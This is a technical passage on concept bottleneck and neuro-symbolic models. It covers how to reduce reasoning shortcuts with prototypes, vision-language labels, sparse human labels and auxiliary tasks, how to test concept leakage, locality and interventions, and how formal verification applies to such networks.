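During training, the network learns to classify labelled examples by this distance and to satisfy the rules on images that have only task labels. In an ordinary network, such images change the extractor only through the rules, which may favour a shortcut. With prototypes, the size of each correction also depends on what the image resembles. Andolfi and Giunchiglia give the example of a picture of a dog, with rules such as "dogs and cats are mammals". The correction is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". In an ordinary network, all four would be about 1.0.

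They tested this on a digit task like the earlier one, in which the training pairs are either both even or both odd, but labelled just one image of each digit. Prototypes raised the concept F1 score of DeepProbLog from 4 to 96 out of 100, and that of Semantic Loss from 4 to 98. Pretraining ordinary networks on the same ten images, plus more than 150 altered copies, gave scores of only 55 for DeepProbLog and 42 for Semantic Loss. On the coloured shapes, however, pretraining reached about 90 and prototypes added at most a few points. Prototypes also helped much less on real dashcam images.

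The method guarantees that one labelled example per concept value leaves no more shortcuts than labelling every image in which that value occurs, provided the embeddings form separate clusters, so that all images with the same value lie nearest to the same prototype. This condition depends on the trained network, so a team cannot confirm it in advance. It is plausible for handwritten digits but less so for "no pedestrian", which covers scenes as different as empty motorways, car parks and rows of parked vans. An image of a person in a wheelchair at night could also lie closer to one of those scenes than to the labelled pedestrians.

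Every value also needs an example. When one was missing in the coloured-shapes task, the program placed a substitute prototype at random near the average of the others, and DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 94 to 65. With two missing, the score fell to 42, compared with 25 for the version without prototypes.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a search through the concept combinations that the rules allow. Earlier prototype methods need a specially written loss for each set of rules. The paper's method, Soft-PNet, instead stores valid combinations before training. For each image, it keeps several combinations that give the correct task label and weights them by how well they match the prototypes. Suppose an image shows a 3 and a 7 but is labelled only with their sum, 10. Nine ordered pairs of digits have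 that sum. If Soft-PNet keeps (3, 7) with a weight of 0.8 and (2, 8) with a weight of 0.2, the network learns to assign the first digit an 80% chance of being 3. As the embeddings improve, the correct pair gains weight.

Over ten runs with one labelled example per digit, Soft-PNet averaged 96% digit accuracy on the odd-and-even task. A version of the older search without prototypes reached 27%. Prototypes with Semantic Loss averaged 85%, well below the result Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported, because some runs still fell into shortcuts. Soft-PNet was more consistent, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points instead of 17. On small Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, both prototype methods were about 99% accurate, and Soft-PNet took half as long to train. Galván-López and colleagues have not yet tried it on driving scenes, where the stored combinations would have to represent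 a vastly larger set. Any combination missing from the store could never become a training target.

### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model, trained on images and text together, can label concepts that nobody has labelled by hand. Developers commonly use one in three ways. CLIP converts an image and a phrase such as "a red object" into embeddings, and their similarity serves as a concept score. Grounding DINO draws a box around each part of the image that matches the phrase and gives it a confidence score, so developers can discard doubtful matches. Developers can also ask a chat model such as LLaVA whether the concept is present. They can then train an extractor on the resulting labels or, with CLIP, feed the scores straight to the inference layer.

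*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares all three with human or otherwise known labels. Each pair in the table gives precision, the share of "present" labels that were correct, and then recall, the share of concepts actually present that the model found. Both are averages over the concepts.

| Images | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
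| Rendered 3D shapes, 42 concepts | 32% / 30% | 18% / 64% | 13% / 13% |
| Celebrity faces, 39 concepts | 58% / 65% | 56% / 54% | 69% / 67% |
| Birds (CUB), 112 concepts | 53% / 58% | 97% / 90% | 92% / 66% |

Even the best result for faces includes many errors. At LLaVA's average rates, if a concept were present in 100 photographs, the model would miss 33 of them and wrongly mark about 30 others. The worst results came from the simplest pictures, whose concepts were mostly plain colours and shapes. The researchers suspect that computer-rendered scenes differ too much from the images these models learned from. A team that trains in a simulator should therefore not assume easy concepts will be labelled well.

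Grounding DINO's labels for birds agree closely with those in the 112-concept version of CUB, but this is weak evidence that the detector found the features in the pictures. That version normally gives every photograph of a species the same labels, which often differ from what a particular photograph shows.

Task accuracy did not reveal the poor labels. On the rendered shapes, a bottleneck model trained on CLIP's scores learned far worse concepts than a model with correct concept labels, but its task F1 was almost as high (96 out of 100, compared with 99). *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024), by Wüst and colleagues, tested vision-language models on puzzles where the task is to find the visual rule that separates two groups of drawings. The overview by Marconato and colleagues cites it as evidence that such models can get even basic concepts wrong.

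The three labelling models in the table are small and old by current standards, so these error rates may not apply to larger ones. The researchers expected that larger models might do better but would need more compute. The practical response is to have people label a few hundred images from the actual task and use those labels to measure the chosen model's error rate on each concept. Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote is unlikely to help, because it will repeat many of its errors.

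### Spreading a few human labels over many images

A vision-language model may place similar images close together in its embedding space even if it labels them incorrectly. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses those positions and takes the concept labels from people.

Their method, VH-CBM, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that estimates the value at one point from labelled points nearby. The influence of a labelled image on a new one is proportional to exp(−d² / 2ρ²), where d is the distance between their embeddings and ρ controls how slowly the influence falls with distance. With ρ = 1, the expression equals 0.61 at a distance of 1 and only 0.01 at a distance of 3. The process also measures uncertainty, which is higher where there are few labels. A simple inference layer then learns the task from the estimated concepts, using every image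 with a task label.

The experiments began with human labels for 40 random images. Five rounds then added 60 images each, for a total of 340, and in these rounds people labeled the concepts VH-CBM was least certain about. The table gives concept F1 scores out of 100. "Machine labels" refers to the best of three models that relied on CLIP or Grounding DINO.

| Images | Share with human labels | Machine labels only | Ordinary bottleneck, 340 labelled | VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 labelled | Ordinary bottleneck, all labelled |
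|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered 3D shapes | 0.7% | 57 | 77 | 91 | 99 |
| Celebrity faces | 1.4% | 58 | 60 | 69 | 77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 42 | 56 | 67 | 65 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 79 | 70 | 82 | 86 |

Using a few human labels worked better than using machine labels on every dataset, with the largest gains on the two whose images least resembled ordinary photographs. On skin lesions, the machine-labelled models ranked images barely better than chance. The concepts in that dataset were seven types of lesion, so the test provides little evidence about visible features such as colour or texture. VH-CBM's calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04 across the datasets, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the machine-labelled models.

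Debole and colleagues also replaced CLIP with DINOv3, an image model that learned without labels. It did about as well overall and better on birds, where it scored 89, so the benefit comes from a good image representation and doesn't require a model that understands text. With DINOv3, a plain linear model trained on the same human labels matched or beat the Gaussian process on faces and skin lesions, so a team could try the linear model first.

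At the rates in the earlier cost estimate, labelling 20 concepts in 340 images with three annotators would take about 28 hours and cost $340 at $12 an hour, or $4,250 for specialists at $150. But 340 images may not be enough, and the method shares the main weakness of prototypes. If the image model represents pedestrians and roadside statues similarly, a label on one will spread to the other. On faces, even an ordinary bottleneck with every label scored only 77, so some concepts stay difficult no matter how many labels the team buys.

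### What task labels can do alone

Some methods need no concept labels. For the earlier example with two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the table shows how many of the 60 readings remain after each method is added.

| Added to the two sums | Readings that fit | A wrong reading of 4, 5, 3 and 2 that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 5, 4, 1, 4 |
| Whether the first digit is larger than the second | 15 | 3, 6, 4, 1 |
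| The product of the digits | 4 | 5, 4, 2, 3 |
| Both of these tasks | 1 | None |
| Reconstruction of the picture | 36 | 3, 6, 1, 4 |

Multiplication is a more informative second task than the comparison, but like addition, it gives the same result when the two digits in a pair are swapped. (Marconato and colleagues say in their overview that the sum and product leave only the correct reading, but swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, preserves both.) The comparison determines the order of the digits, so the three tasks together leave no shortcuts. In the previous section's experiment, adding the multiplication task was enough because the training pairs shared digits. For a real application, someone has to record a second answer for each image, and there is no general method for inventing a task that removes every shortcut.

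Like the stop rule, reconstruction rules out readings that merge digits, such as 5, 4, 1, 4, but not readings that keep a different name for each digit, such as 3, 6, 1, 4. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to street scenes. To redraw a pedestrian, a model needs to separate the person from the rest of the picture, and people or another program may have to outline the objects first.

These figures already assume that the network processes each object separately. With only the first two sums, this makes no difference, because no digit appears in both. Once the training data also include 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, separate processing leaves only the correct reading, as described earlier. A network that takes in both digits at once could still report a different pair for each picture. There are 10 pairs that sum to 9, 6 that sum to 5, 9 that sum to 10 and 9 that sum to 8, which gives 10 × 6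 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 possible readings. Separate processing stops the network from reading the same object differently depending on what appears with it, but doesn't stop it from misreading an object consistently. On the road, it also depends on a detector that finds each object correctly, so detection errors become concept errors.

Adding a rule can also help. Suppose the developers specify that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. An extractor that recognises green lights correctly can then no longer report a red light when a pedestrian steps out at a green one. This works only if the training data include such scenes and the rule is true of them, which it may not be at a junction with several lights.

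Other methods, such as the entropy penalty from the digit experiments, change only the training penalty. Contrastive learning trains the extractor to produce the same concepts for altered copies of an image and different concepts for different images. It discourages merged concepts much as reconstruction does, and is easier to train, but an unsuitable alteration can change the image's meaning. For example, rotating a handwritten digit may turn it into another digit. Smoothing prevents the extractor from being certain of any combination of concepts. It can still leave a shortcut in place, because a model that splits its probability equally between "pedestrian only" and "red light only" stops every time. Smoothing also works against concept labels, which push the extractor towards certainty.

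An alternative that needs few labels is to train without concept labels and name the outputs afterwards. With a few labelled pictures, the developers could find that the swapping extractor's "red light" output means "pedestrian". They could then exchange the two names, both on the outputs and wherever the rules use them. Renaming cannot repair the merging extractor, because its single output does not show which hazard was present. Marconato and colleagues consider it unlikely in their overview that a model will by chance learn concepts that are correct apart from their names, so renaming works best after other methods have prevented merging.

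### Choosing among the options

A team can combine several of these methods. For a driving model, the team could add the ambulance's correct action as a second task, label a few varied examples of each remaining concept, and then use active learning to find the scenes where extractors still disagree. But each extra penalty adds another weight to tune, and some penalties conflict with each other, as smoothing and concept labels do.

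The team still needs separate human labels for testing. Images chosen by active learning are unsuitable because they are unusually difficult for the model and do not represent the scenes it will process in use. Machine-made test labels could contain the same errors as the training labels, in which case testing would not reveal them.

| Option | Labels needed for training | Guarantee | Typical failure |
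|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning with bears or NeSyDM | Concept labels for selected objects or images; 50 after an initial 10 in a synthetic test | None that it will find every ambiguity | The model is confident about a wrong concept, so nobody checks it |
| Prototypes | At least one example of each concept value | As few shortcuts as labelling every example, if the embeddings form separate clusters | Concepts that vary widely in appearance or have no example |
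| Vision-language model | No human concept labels | None | Consistent errors, especially on unfamiliar kinds of image |
| A few human labels spread by VH-CBM | 340 images in the tests | None | Concepts that the image model does not separate |
| Second task | Another task label for each image | Removes every reading that fails the second task | Swaps that leave both answers unchanged |
| Reconstruction | None | Rules out merged concepts if the model can redraw the input accurately | Swapped concepts; complex scenes |
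| Separate processing | No concept labels, but the location of each object | Rules out readings that change with the surrounding objects | Consistent misreadings; objects the detector misses |
| Entropy, contrastive or smoothing penalties | None | None that the concepts will be correct | Swapped concepts |
| Naming the outputs after training | A few concept labels | Correct names only if each output already matches one concept | Merged concepts |

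## Testing whether the concepts mean what their names say

An approver can compare a trained model's predicted concepts with human labels kept back for testing. This exposes many faults, including those in both faulty extractors from the driving example. But an extractor can match the labels for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia network did. Further tests therefore check what information the concept scores carry, which part of the image they depend on, what happens when someone corrects them, and whether people who see them make better decisions.

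### Concept accuracy and collapse

Average accuracy over all concepts can hide a complete failure on a rare one. If 3% of scenes contain a pedestrian, an extractor that never outputs "pedestrian" is right about that concept in 97% of scenes. The approver therefore needs to know, for each concept, what share of real instances the extractor finds and what share of its detections are correct.

Results for each combination matter too, because an extractor may recognise pedestrians well at red lights and badly at green ones. A confusion matrix shows this, with a row for each true combination and a column for each predicted one. If the approver tested the merging extractor, which outputs "red light" for either hazard, on 100 scenes of each kind, the matrix would be:

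| In the scene | Predicted neither | Predicted pedestrian only | Predicted red light only | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Two of the columns are empty, because the extractor uses only two of the four possible outputs. Bortolotti and colleagues summarise this in a score called concept collapse:

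collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of combinations in the matrix, and p is the number of columns with at least one entry. The merging extractor scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and an accurate extractor scores 0.

The swapping extractor exchanges "pedestrian only" and "red light only", but it also scores 0 because it still uses all four outputs. Collapse therefore detects merged concepts but not swapped ones. The score is also sensitive to single errors. If the merging extractor output "pedestrian only" for one scene out of 400, a third column would count as used and its score would halve to 0.25.

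The table gives some of Bortolotti and colleagues' results, with F1 scores out of 100. The bottleneck models had concept labels for only a few examples.

| Task | Model | Task label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even or odd digits | DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | 0.61 |
| Sums of even or odd digits | Bottleneck | 89 | 44 | 0.09 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 | 0.69 |
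| Patterns of coloured shapes | Logic Tensor Networks | 77 | 35 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 0.86 |
| Synthetic driving scenes | Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 0.81 |

On the coloured shapes, Logic Tensor Networks had no collapse, yet their concepts were poor. A low collapse score is therefore not evidence that the concepts are right, though a high score is a useful warning.

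Rare combinations need enough test images. If an extractor makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen images of one kind, its true error rate on that kind could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 30 images without a mistake, the error rate could still be nearly 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 images without a mistake.

The test labels must also describe the individual images. Saralajew and colleagues trained and tested two common kinds of model on CUB's class labels, and both reached about 95% concept accuracy. Class labels agree with per-image labels only about 82% of the time, so a model that described each photograph faithfully would have scored about 82%. The higher score suggests that the models recognised the species and output its typical concepts. When the models were trained and tested on per-image labels instead, accuracy was about 80%.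 Even that overstates how well they detected the concepts, since the AUC was only 0.64 for the ordinary bottleneck and 0.67 for the other model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

If a team has few concept labels, it can also test the extractor under a new rule. Bortolotti and colleagues tested their synthetic driving models in the ambulance scenario. The task label score fell from 80 to 62 for DeepProbLog and from 82 to 72 for Logic Tensor Networks. This test requires only the correct actions under the new rule, but it misses any confusion between concepts that still leads to those actions.

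### Information hidden in the scores

Concept scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both count as "present" when measuring accuracy, but an inference layer can use the difference between them. Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from ravens and its only concept is "black wings", which both birds have. If the extractor outputs 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens, the inference layer can learn to classify anything above 0.94 as a raven. The model gets both the concept and the species right every time, but "black wings" does not explain how it distinguished the birds.

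This is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted score, C is the true concept and Y is the task label. If crows and ravens are equally common, the true concept gives 0 bits of information about the species, while the score gives 1 bit, enough to settle the question. Leakage can also occur between concepts, for example when the score for "black wings" reveals more about the beak than the true wing colour does.

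Researchers first demonstrated the problem in 2021. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, by Mahinpei and colleagues, reports that soft scores encode unwanted extra information, which can make the inference layer harder to interpret. In the same year, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, they showed that a concept predictor can be accurate without relying only on features of that concept. They also found that jointly trained models encoded information about the task label beyond the concepts.

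One way to measure leakage is to train a separate simple classifier, called a probe, on the concept scores alone. Saralajew and colleagues compared the accuracy of such probes with that of the models themselves at identifying 200 bird species. The concept embedding model in the table is the side-channel design described earlier.

| Model | Concept labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | Probe on concept scores | Probe on scores rounded to yes or no |
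|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | Per class | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding model | Per class | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model | Per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With per-image labels, the concept embedding model was 15 percentage points more accurate than the probe trained on its scores. A probe trained on its internal embeddings recovered the full accuracy, so the embeddings held information missing from the scores an inspector would see. The small gaps for the ordinary bottleneck may only reflect differences in how the researchers trained the probe and the model.

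The scores also contained information beyond the named concepts. With per-image labels, the probe on the ordinary bottleneck's scores reached 57.2% accuracy, compared with the 37.5% reached from the human labels. Rounding the scores to yes or no, a common remedy, lowered the probe's accuracy only to 52.1%. A pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers can still identify a species, even if the individual answers describe the bird poorly. A probe does not show whether the extra information is legitimate.

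*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores based on information theory, one for leakage about the task label and one for leakage between concepts. Scores like these can help a team compare designs, but the mutual information of predicted concepts can only be estimated, because the concepts are usually continuous.

### Replacing the concepts with nonsense

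When a model gets its concepts from a vision-language model, the team can run a simpler check by replacing the concept names with irrelevant words, retraining the model and seeing whether its accuracy falls. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried random strings such as "yeoxs" and vocabulary from Roman law. Some models still achieved more than 85% accuracy on photographs from 100 classes.

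This happens because both parts of these models were linear. If z is the list of numbers that represents the image, the concept scores are W_c z and the final answer is W_f W_c z, where W_c and W_f are tables of weights. Multiplying the two tables gives a single table W, so the model computes W z, as an ordinary linear classifier does. With enough concepts, training can produce almost any W, regardless of what the concepts are called. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) describes how the problem grows as the number of concepts approaches the length of z. If an image is represented by 512 numbers, 512 suitably different concept scores are enough to reconstruct all of those numbers.

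Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step between the image representation and the concept scores, so that the two tables no longer reduce to one. Wang and Paschke instead arrange the decision as a tree in which each branch uses only a few concepts. Teams should repeat the test with irrelevant names, whichever design they use. If accuracy barely falls, the concept names contribute little to the model's answers and should not appear in its explanations.

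### When leakage may be benign

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because real concept lists are almost always incomplete and a model limited to them would make too many mistakes. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information makes up for what the list leaves out, and if the information about each listed concept stays in the part of the model that changes when someone corrects that concept.

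To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga penalizes the model during training for predicting the wrong task label when all the listed concepts have their true values. The main test used only 22 bird concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which has very little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values beside the concepts identified 73.3%, with almost the same concept AUC (0.937 versus 0.939). Correcting its concepts also raised its accuracy.

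The leaky model also appeared to use the concepts in a similar way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the inference layer. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of these, about as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the additional penalty, the overlap was only 2.0. However, the five largest weights do not show how much the 500 unlabelled values contribute together.

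For an approver, this argument's main gap is that it sets shortcuts aside. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model exploit spurious correlations, but treats this as a general weakness of neural networks and does not try to rule it out. The additional 26 percentage points came from information that none of the named concepts covers. That may be acceptable for identifying birds, but in a clinic the same channel could carry the make of the scanner. A team that allows leakage therefore has to test the side channel as it would test an ordinary network, with data from other hospitals or altered backgrounds.

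### Concepts read from the wrong place

An extractor can also infer a concept from something else in the image. If pedestrians are present in 95% of red-light scenes and absent from 95% of the others, an extractor that detects only red lights will be right about pedestrians 95% of the time. Held-out labels will reveal the fault only if the test set has enough scenes with a red light or pedestrians but not both.

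*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether concept scores depend on the right part of the image. The researchers trained models on simple pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent, so the data offered no shortcut. The models identified every shape correctly, but their concept scores still depended on irrelevant pixels. When an algorithm altered the picture outside a shape's position to change that shape's score as much as possible, the scores shifted by at least 0.4 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks.

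These alterations could look unlike any real photograph, so the researchers also covered parts of real photographs. Covering the part of a bird that a concept described changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, while covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For example, the model could still predict the tail's colour when the tail was hidden, apparently from the head and body. In photographs of everyday objects, covering the relevant object changed the score by 0.144, while covering an unrelated one changed it by 0.095.

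A sound extractor's concept score should change a lot when the evidence for the concept is covered and hardly at all when something else is. In a concept embedding model, covering the relevant part of the bird changed the score by only 0.035, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.034. The approver needs both figures, because a small change from covering an unrelated part is not a good sign if covering the relevant part changes the score just as little.

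Raman and colleagues compared a concept's scores across images in which its true value was the same but other concepts differed. The largest gaps shrank as the training data covered more combinations of concepts. Training for less time, penalising large weights and training on deliberately altered images did not solve the problem without reducing accuracy.

Saralajew and colleagues restricted what each concept score could depend on. They trained models on the bird photographs with class labels, then measured how well a probe could identify the species from the concept scores.

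| Area available to each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the information about the species therefore came from outside a small patch, although the smallest patches were also too small to show some concepts. Restricting the area did not guarantee that the model used the right patch. Models trained on class labels often used the bird's head instead. When the researchers blurred the relevant part, scores in the 33-pixel model fell by 0.755 for concepts about the head and by 0.135 for the others, on a scale from −1 to 1.

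In the same test on a concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. An inspector watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the changed prediction.

### Designs that show their evidence

Some newer models let a person check each concept against the image. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes GenCBM, which converts a medical image into a code and predicts the concepts from that code. An image generator can redraw the image from the same code. To find the evidence for a concept, GenCBM alters the code to make the concept stronger or weaker, redraws the image at several strengths and marks the pixels that change most. It keeps the regions that appear in at least five of the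 resulting maps.

If strengthening "collapsed lung" made the generator draw a chest tube, a radiologist could see that the model had learned the wrong feature. The concepts were about as accurate as those of the best competing models, with an average F1 of 63% on skin images and 39% on chest X-rays. Fang and colleagues judged the maps better than those of other methods by comparing example pictures, but did not measure how often the marked region was correct. The maps also depend on the generator, which may fail to reproduce a small detail that matters.

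In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), the model matches each part of an image to one of a limited set of learned examples, called prototypes, and takes its concepts from the matching prototype. A person can check in advance that each prototype has the right concepts. But the method requires a program that divides the image into parts. Saralajew and colleagues point out that on the bird photographs, where no such program was used, the model treated the whole image as a single part. A prototype with the right concepts could then still match a bird photograph because of its background.

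### Correcting the model with masks

When an extractor looks in the wrong place, more labels of the same kind may not help, because a label records that a beak is yellow but not where the beak is. People can supply the missing information by marking the irrelevant pixels on each training image. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed training with such masks in 2017. Applied to a concept score, their method adds a penalty of the form

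mask penalty = Σ_d (A_d × ∂s/∂x_d)²

- x_d is the value of pixel d, and s is the concept score.
- A_d is 1 if a person marked the pixel as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.
- ∂s/∂x_d measures how much a small change to the pixel would change the score.

If the score for "yellow beak" depends on sky pixels, the penalty is large, and training pushes the extractor to use other pixels. The skin model Derma, one of the competitors in Fang and colleagues' comparison, was trained with related annotations, in which people mark where each concept appears. It located lesions better than most other models, and its concept F1 of 63% equalled GenCBM's.

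Masks take more work than yes-or-no labels because someone has to draw them. The penalty also applies only to small changes, so replacing the whole background may still alter the score. The team should therefore repeat the covering test after training. Some shortcuts have no location to mark. For example, a scanner may change the contrast of an entire X-ray.

A mask also cannot separate two properties of the same object. Bortolotti and colleagues describe CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-rendered scenes with misleading features built in. In one class, every scene contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube is always grey in the training images. The cube's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. In 2021, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting therefore let people use concepts to correct the model's explanation, with feedback such as "do not use colour for this class". This can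 stop the inference layer from relying on an accidental concept, but only if the extractor already recognises colour and shape correctly.

### When corrections help and when they do harm

An intervention corrects the task label when the extractor predicted a concept incorrectly and the inference layer maps the true value to the right label. For example, if the extractor misses a pedestrian at a green light, changing "pedestrian" to "present" makes the car stop.

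Correcting every concept tests only the inference layer, because none of the extractor's outputs remain. A model can therefore pass this test with a useless extractor. A neuro-symbolic predictor with the right rules gives the correct result by design.

Correcting only some of the concepts can make the task label wrong. Suppose the merging extractor is given an image of a pedestrian at a green light and outputs "red light, no pedestrian", so the car stops. An inspector then corrects "red light" to "green light". The concepts now show no red light and no pedestrian, so the rule allows the car to go. The two concept errors had cancelled each other out, and the inspector removed only one. If the inspector had corrected "no pedestrian" first, the car would have stayed stopped after both corrections. An approver should therefore test corrections one at a time and in different orders.

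Leakage can cause similar harm. Suppose an extractor often gets "pedestrian" wrong in the dark, and a side channel passes information about darkness to the inference layer. The inference layer may learn to reverse the "pedestrian" value in dark images. When a person corrects the value, the layer still reverses it, so the correction makes the answer wrong.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, prove that this can happen even when leakage comes very close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for being benign. The harm can be as large as one likes, because the conditions concern where the information is stored and not how the inference layer responds when someone changes part of it. (Espinosa Zarlenga is also one of this paper's authors.)

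To test how common such harm is, they then trained models with side channels on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average task loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before any corrections. The harm tended to be greater when the concept list left out more of the information needed to identify the species.

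To reduce it, Verghese and colleagues added another penalty during training:

penalty = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

The average covers randomly chosen sets of corrected concepts. Only corrections that raise the loss add to it, each by the amount of the increase. With both penalties, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%.

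These increases are small, but they are averages over all the test images, so the effect on a single image could be much larger. The researchers also corrected the concepts in random order, whereas a radiologist would probably start with those that looked most important or most obviously wrong. A team should test the orders its own users are likely to follow.

### Whether people make better decisions

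Even accurate concepts help oversight only if people can use them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, they distinguished two sparrow species, using visible features such as "striped chest". Each model had six concepts.

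Participants judged 10 items each and received no feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four levels of support.

| Support | Correct answers, emails | Correct answers, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
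| Predicted label and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support were better than no support, but they did not differ significantly from each other. With sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, and neither was significantly better than the label alone. People who saw the concepts did only slightly better than the model, which was right 80% of the time.

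The concepts did help some people resist the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. In the sparrow experiment, participants were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they did not. The email experiment showed no such difference, perhaps because people found it harder to judge whether a concept such as "time pressure" applied.

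About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so. Excluding them raised accuracy in the interactive sparrow group to 86%, significantly above the 79% for participants who saw only the label. The people who used the feature may already have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because excluding such participants from the email experiment did not improve its results. In both experiments, participants who changed concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the label to agree that the system could outperform a novice.

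The sparrow experiment was a favourable test, with only two possible answers. The researchers chose photographs that clearly showed all six concepts and checked the concept labels by hand. Even so, participants changed only 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong, and 5% of those it had got right. With emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. A team that relies on users to catch faulty concepts should therefore expect them to miss many, and should measure the miss rate among the model's intended users.

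## Using concept networks in formal verification

Tests on labelled images cover only the images collected. Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a defined set, which usually contains infinitely many. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that mathematical methods for checking programs can, in principle, apply to a neural network because it follows a precise sequence of instructions, even though nobody writes it by hand.

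### From a property to a proof or a counterexample

A property combines a condition with a requirement, such as "if the detector fires, the car brakes". To check it, a program translates the networks and the property's negation into equations and inequalities. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies them all. This input would be a counterexample, since it meets the condition but violates the requirement. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every input.

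Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and a detector fires if x is above 0.5. A second network computes max(0, x − 0.3), and the car brakes if the result is above 0.1. In a counterexample, x would have to be above 0.5 for the detector to fire, but no more than 0.4 for the car not to brake. No number satisfies both, which proves that the car brakes whenever the detector fires. If the car braked only when the result was above 0.3, any x above 0.5 but no more than 0.6 would be a counterexample.

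Many networks consist of units like this one, called ReLUs. Each computes a weighted sum s of its inputs and outputs max(0, s), so the solver has to consider one case where s is positive and one where it isn't. Once the solver fixes the case for every unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which are easy to solve. But 60 units have 2⁶⁰ combinations of cases, more than a billion billion. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* that the exact problem is NP-hard and that exact methods do not scale to large networks.

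A faster approach calculates a range that must contain each unit's output, one layer at a time. In the first version of the example, the detector fires for x between 0.5 and 1. The second network's result then lies between 0.2 and 0.7, which is always enough for the car to brake. But the ranges can be too wide. If two units both output x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the calculated range is −1 to 1. A failed proof therefore does not show that the network is unsafe, although a successful one is valid.

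### Why "brake at a stop sign" cannot be written in pixels

A solver needs the condition written as constraints on the input numbers. This is easy for robustness to small changes, which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes as the most studied property. The developer takes one photograph and requires the network to give the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount, ε. If the photograph shows a stop sign, a proof guarantees the same answer for nearly identical copies of that photograph, but not for photographs of other stop signs.

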